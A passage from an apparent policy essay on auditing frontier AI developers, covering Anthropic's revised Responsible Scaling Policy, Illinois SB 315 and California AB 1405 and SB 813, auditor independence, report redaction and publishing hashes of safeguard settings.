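How much an embedded evaluator adds depends on her powers, which the word "embedded" doesn't specify. Like any auditor, she would need records taken directly from the systems. She would also need permission to report her findings to someone outside the company, and the managers she watches shouldn't be able to end her contract as soon as she objects. Without these powers, she would be little more independent than the company's internal team. Even with them, she could detect changes but not prevent them unless the company's systems also required her approval.

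### When a company changes its rules openly

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

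Anthropic published the new policy, so the change wasn't silent. It also differs from an engineer's edit at night, because the previous version had a form of maker-checker, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The technical controls in the earlier sections would not stop such a revision. They would only confirm that an authorised group had made it, which was already known. They cannot establish whether the change was wise, or fair to those who had relied on the old pledge.

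The Illinois act wouldn't have prevented it either. If the act's framework rules had applied, Anthropic would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would have checked the company against the new commitments. A developer that expects to break its framework can therefore amend it first, as long as the new version still covers the required topics and the developer doesn't make misleading statements about it.

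A company may have good reason to amend a commitment, such as discovering that an old safeguard doesn't work or that it made a promise without understanding the technology. But people who rely on a promise need something the company can't amend alone, such as a legal minimum standard, a contract, or a vote held by outsiders like the one the bookkeeping company's clients had under CCF. The accord's board committee is weaker, because the board is part of the company even if the committee's members are independent of its managers.

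### The case for compulsory audits, and the objections

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The limits of outside testing support her point, since someone with access to the company's records has to examine them.

When audits are voluntary, a company can refuse to give auditors access, and the company least willing to give it may be the one whose controls most need testing. Compulsory audits remove the option to refuse. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves. The case for compulsory audits is strongest for developers whose mistakes could harm people who have no contract with them and so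 can't demand an audit.

The most serious objection is that the company being audited usually pays the auditor. The new texts deal with this differently.

| Text | Rule on payment and financial ties | Rule on jobs and other relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer may pay, but not according to the result; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The report must disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest |
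| California AB 1405, registered auditors | No financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | No seeking a job with the company during the audit; no assigning staff who were responsible for the subject there in the past 12 months |
| California SB 813, criteria for IVOs | The company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | No operational or management dependence on the company |
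| White House Accord | The auditor must be "independent" | The same single word |

A ban on payment by result prevents one crude form of corruption, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois doesn't limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor. California applies separation of duties to the auditors themselves by barring registered auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. However, its rule on taking jobs with audited companies appears to have been weakened. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining the company within 12 months after an audit, according to CalMatters' record. The final law, according to its digest, only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

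A state could collect the fees and choose the auditors itself. Illinois already requires large developers to share the cost of administering the act, so it has a way to collect money from them. Public selection would bring risks, such as political appointments or a slow agency, but it would stop developers from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

Critics also fear that audits will become checklists, and the Illinois approach is particularly vulnerable because it can reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that "senior staff review changes to safeguards", while another promises that two named people approve the exact file. The second developer has the better control, but its auditor has far more ways to find a deviation. A conscientious auditor could still criticise the first developer in the required assessment of internal controls. A common minimum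 standard for changes to safeguards would be better, since neither developer could avoid it by writing a vaguer framework.

A public list of every filter and its weaknesses would help attackers, so Illinois lets developers redact the published report to protect security or trade secrets. Developers must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow. The act entitles the state to see the report, but only with the permitted redactions. The public could therefore learn that a company had "substantially complied" without learning which controls the auditor tested.

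Attestation could reduce this conflict. A developer could publish a hash of its safeguards' settings instead of the settings themselves, and outsiders would see whenever the settings changed. If the settings file is short, the developer would have to add a random value before hashing it, or somebody could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. The auditor would still need to read the settings to find out whether a change had strengthened a safeguard or removed it.

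Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois act than to a general duty. Even a $5 million audit would cost a company above the threshold at most 1% of its revenue. For the bookkeeping company, the same duty could cost more than the invoice agent saves. A smaller requirement would suit it better, such as two approvers for payment limits and a log that its administrator can't edit.

Qualified auditors may be scarce. Illinois requires auditors to have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models, and many such experts have presumably worked for the laboratories they would audit. A strict ban on past relationships would leave fewer qualified auditors, but a looser rule would let people audit their former colleagues. California's 12-month rule is a compromise, though someone who left a laboratory 13 months ago may still have friends there or own shares in it.
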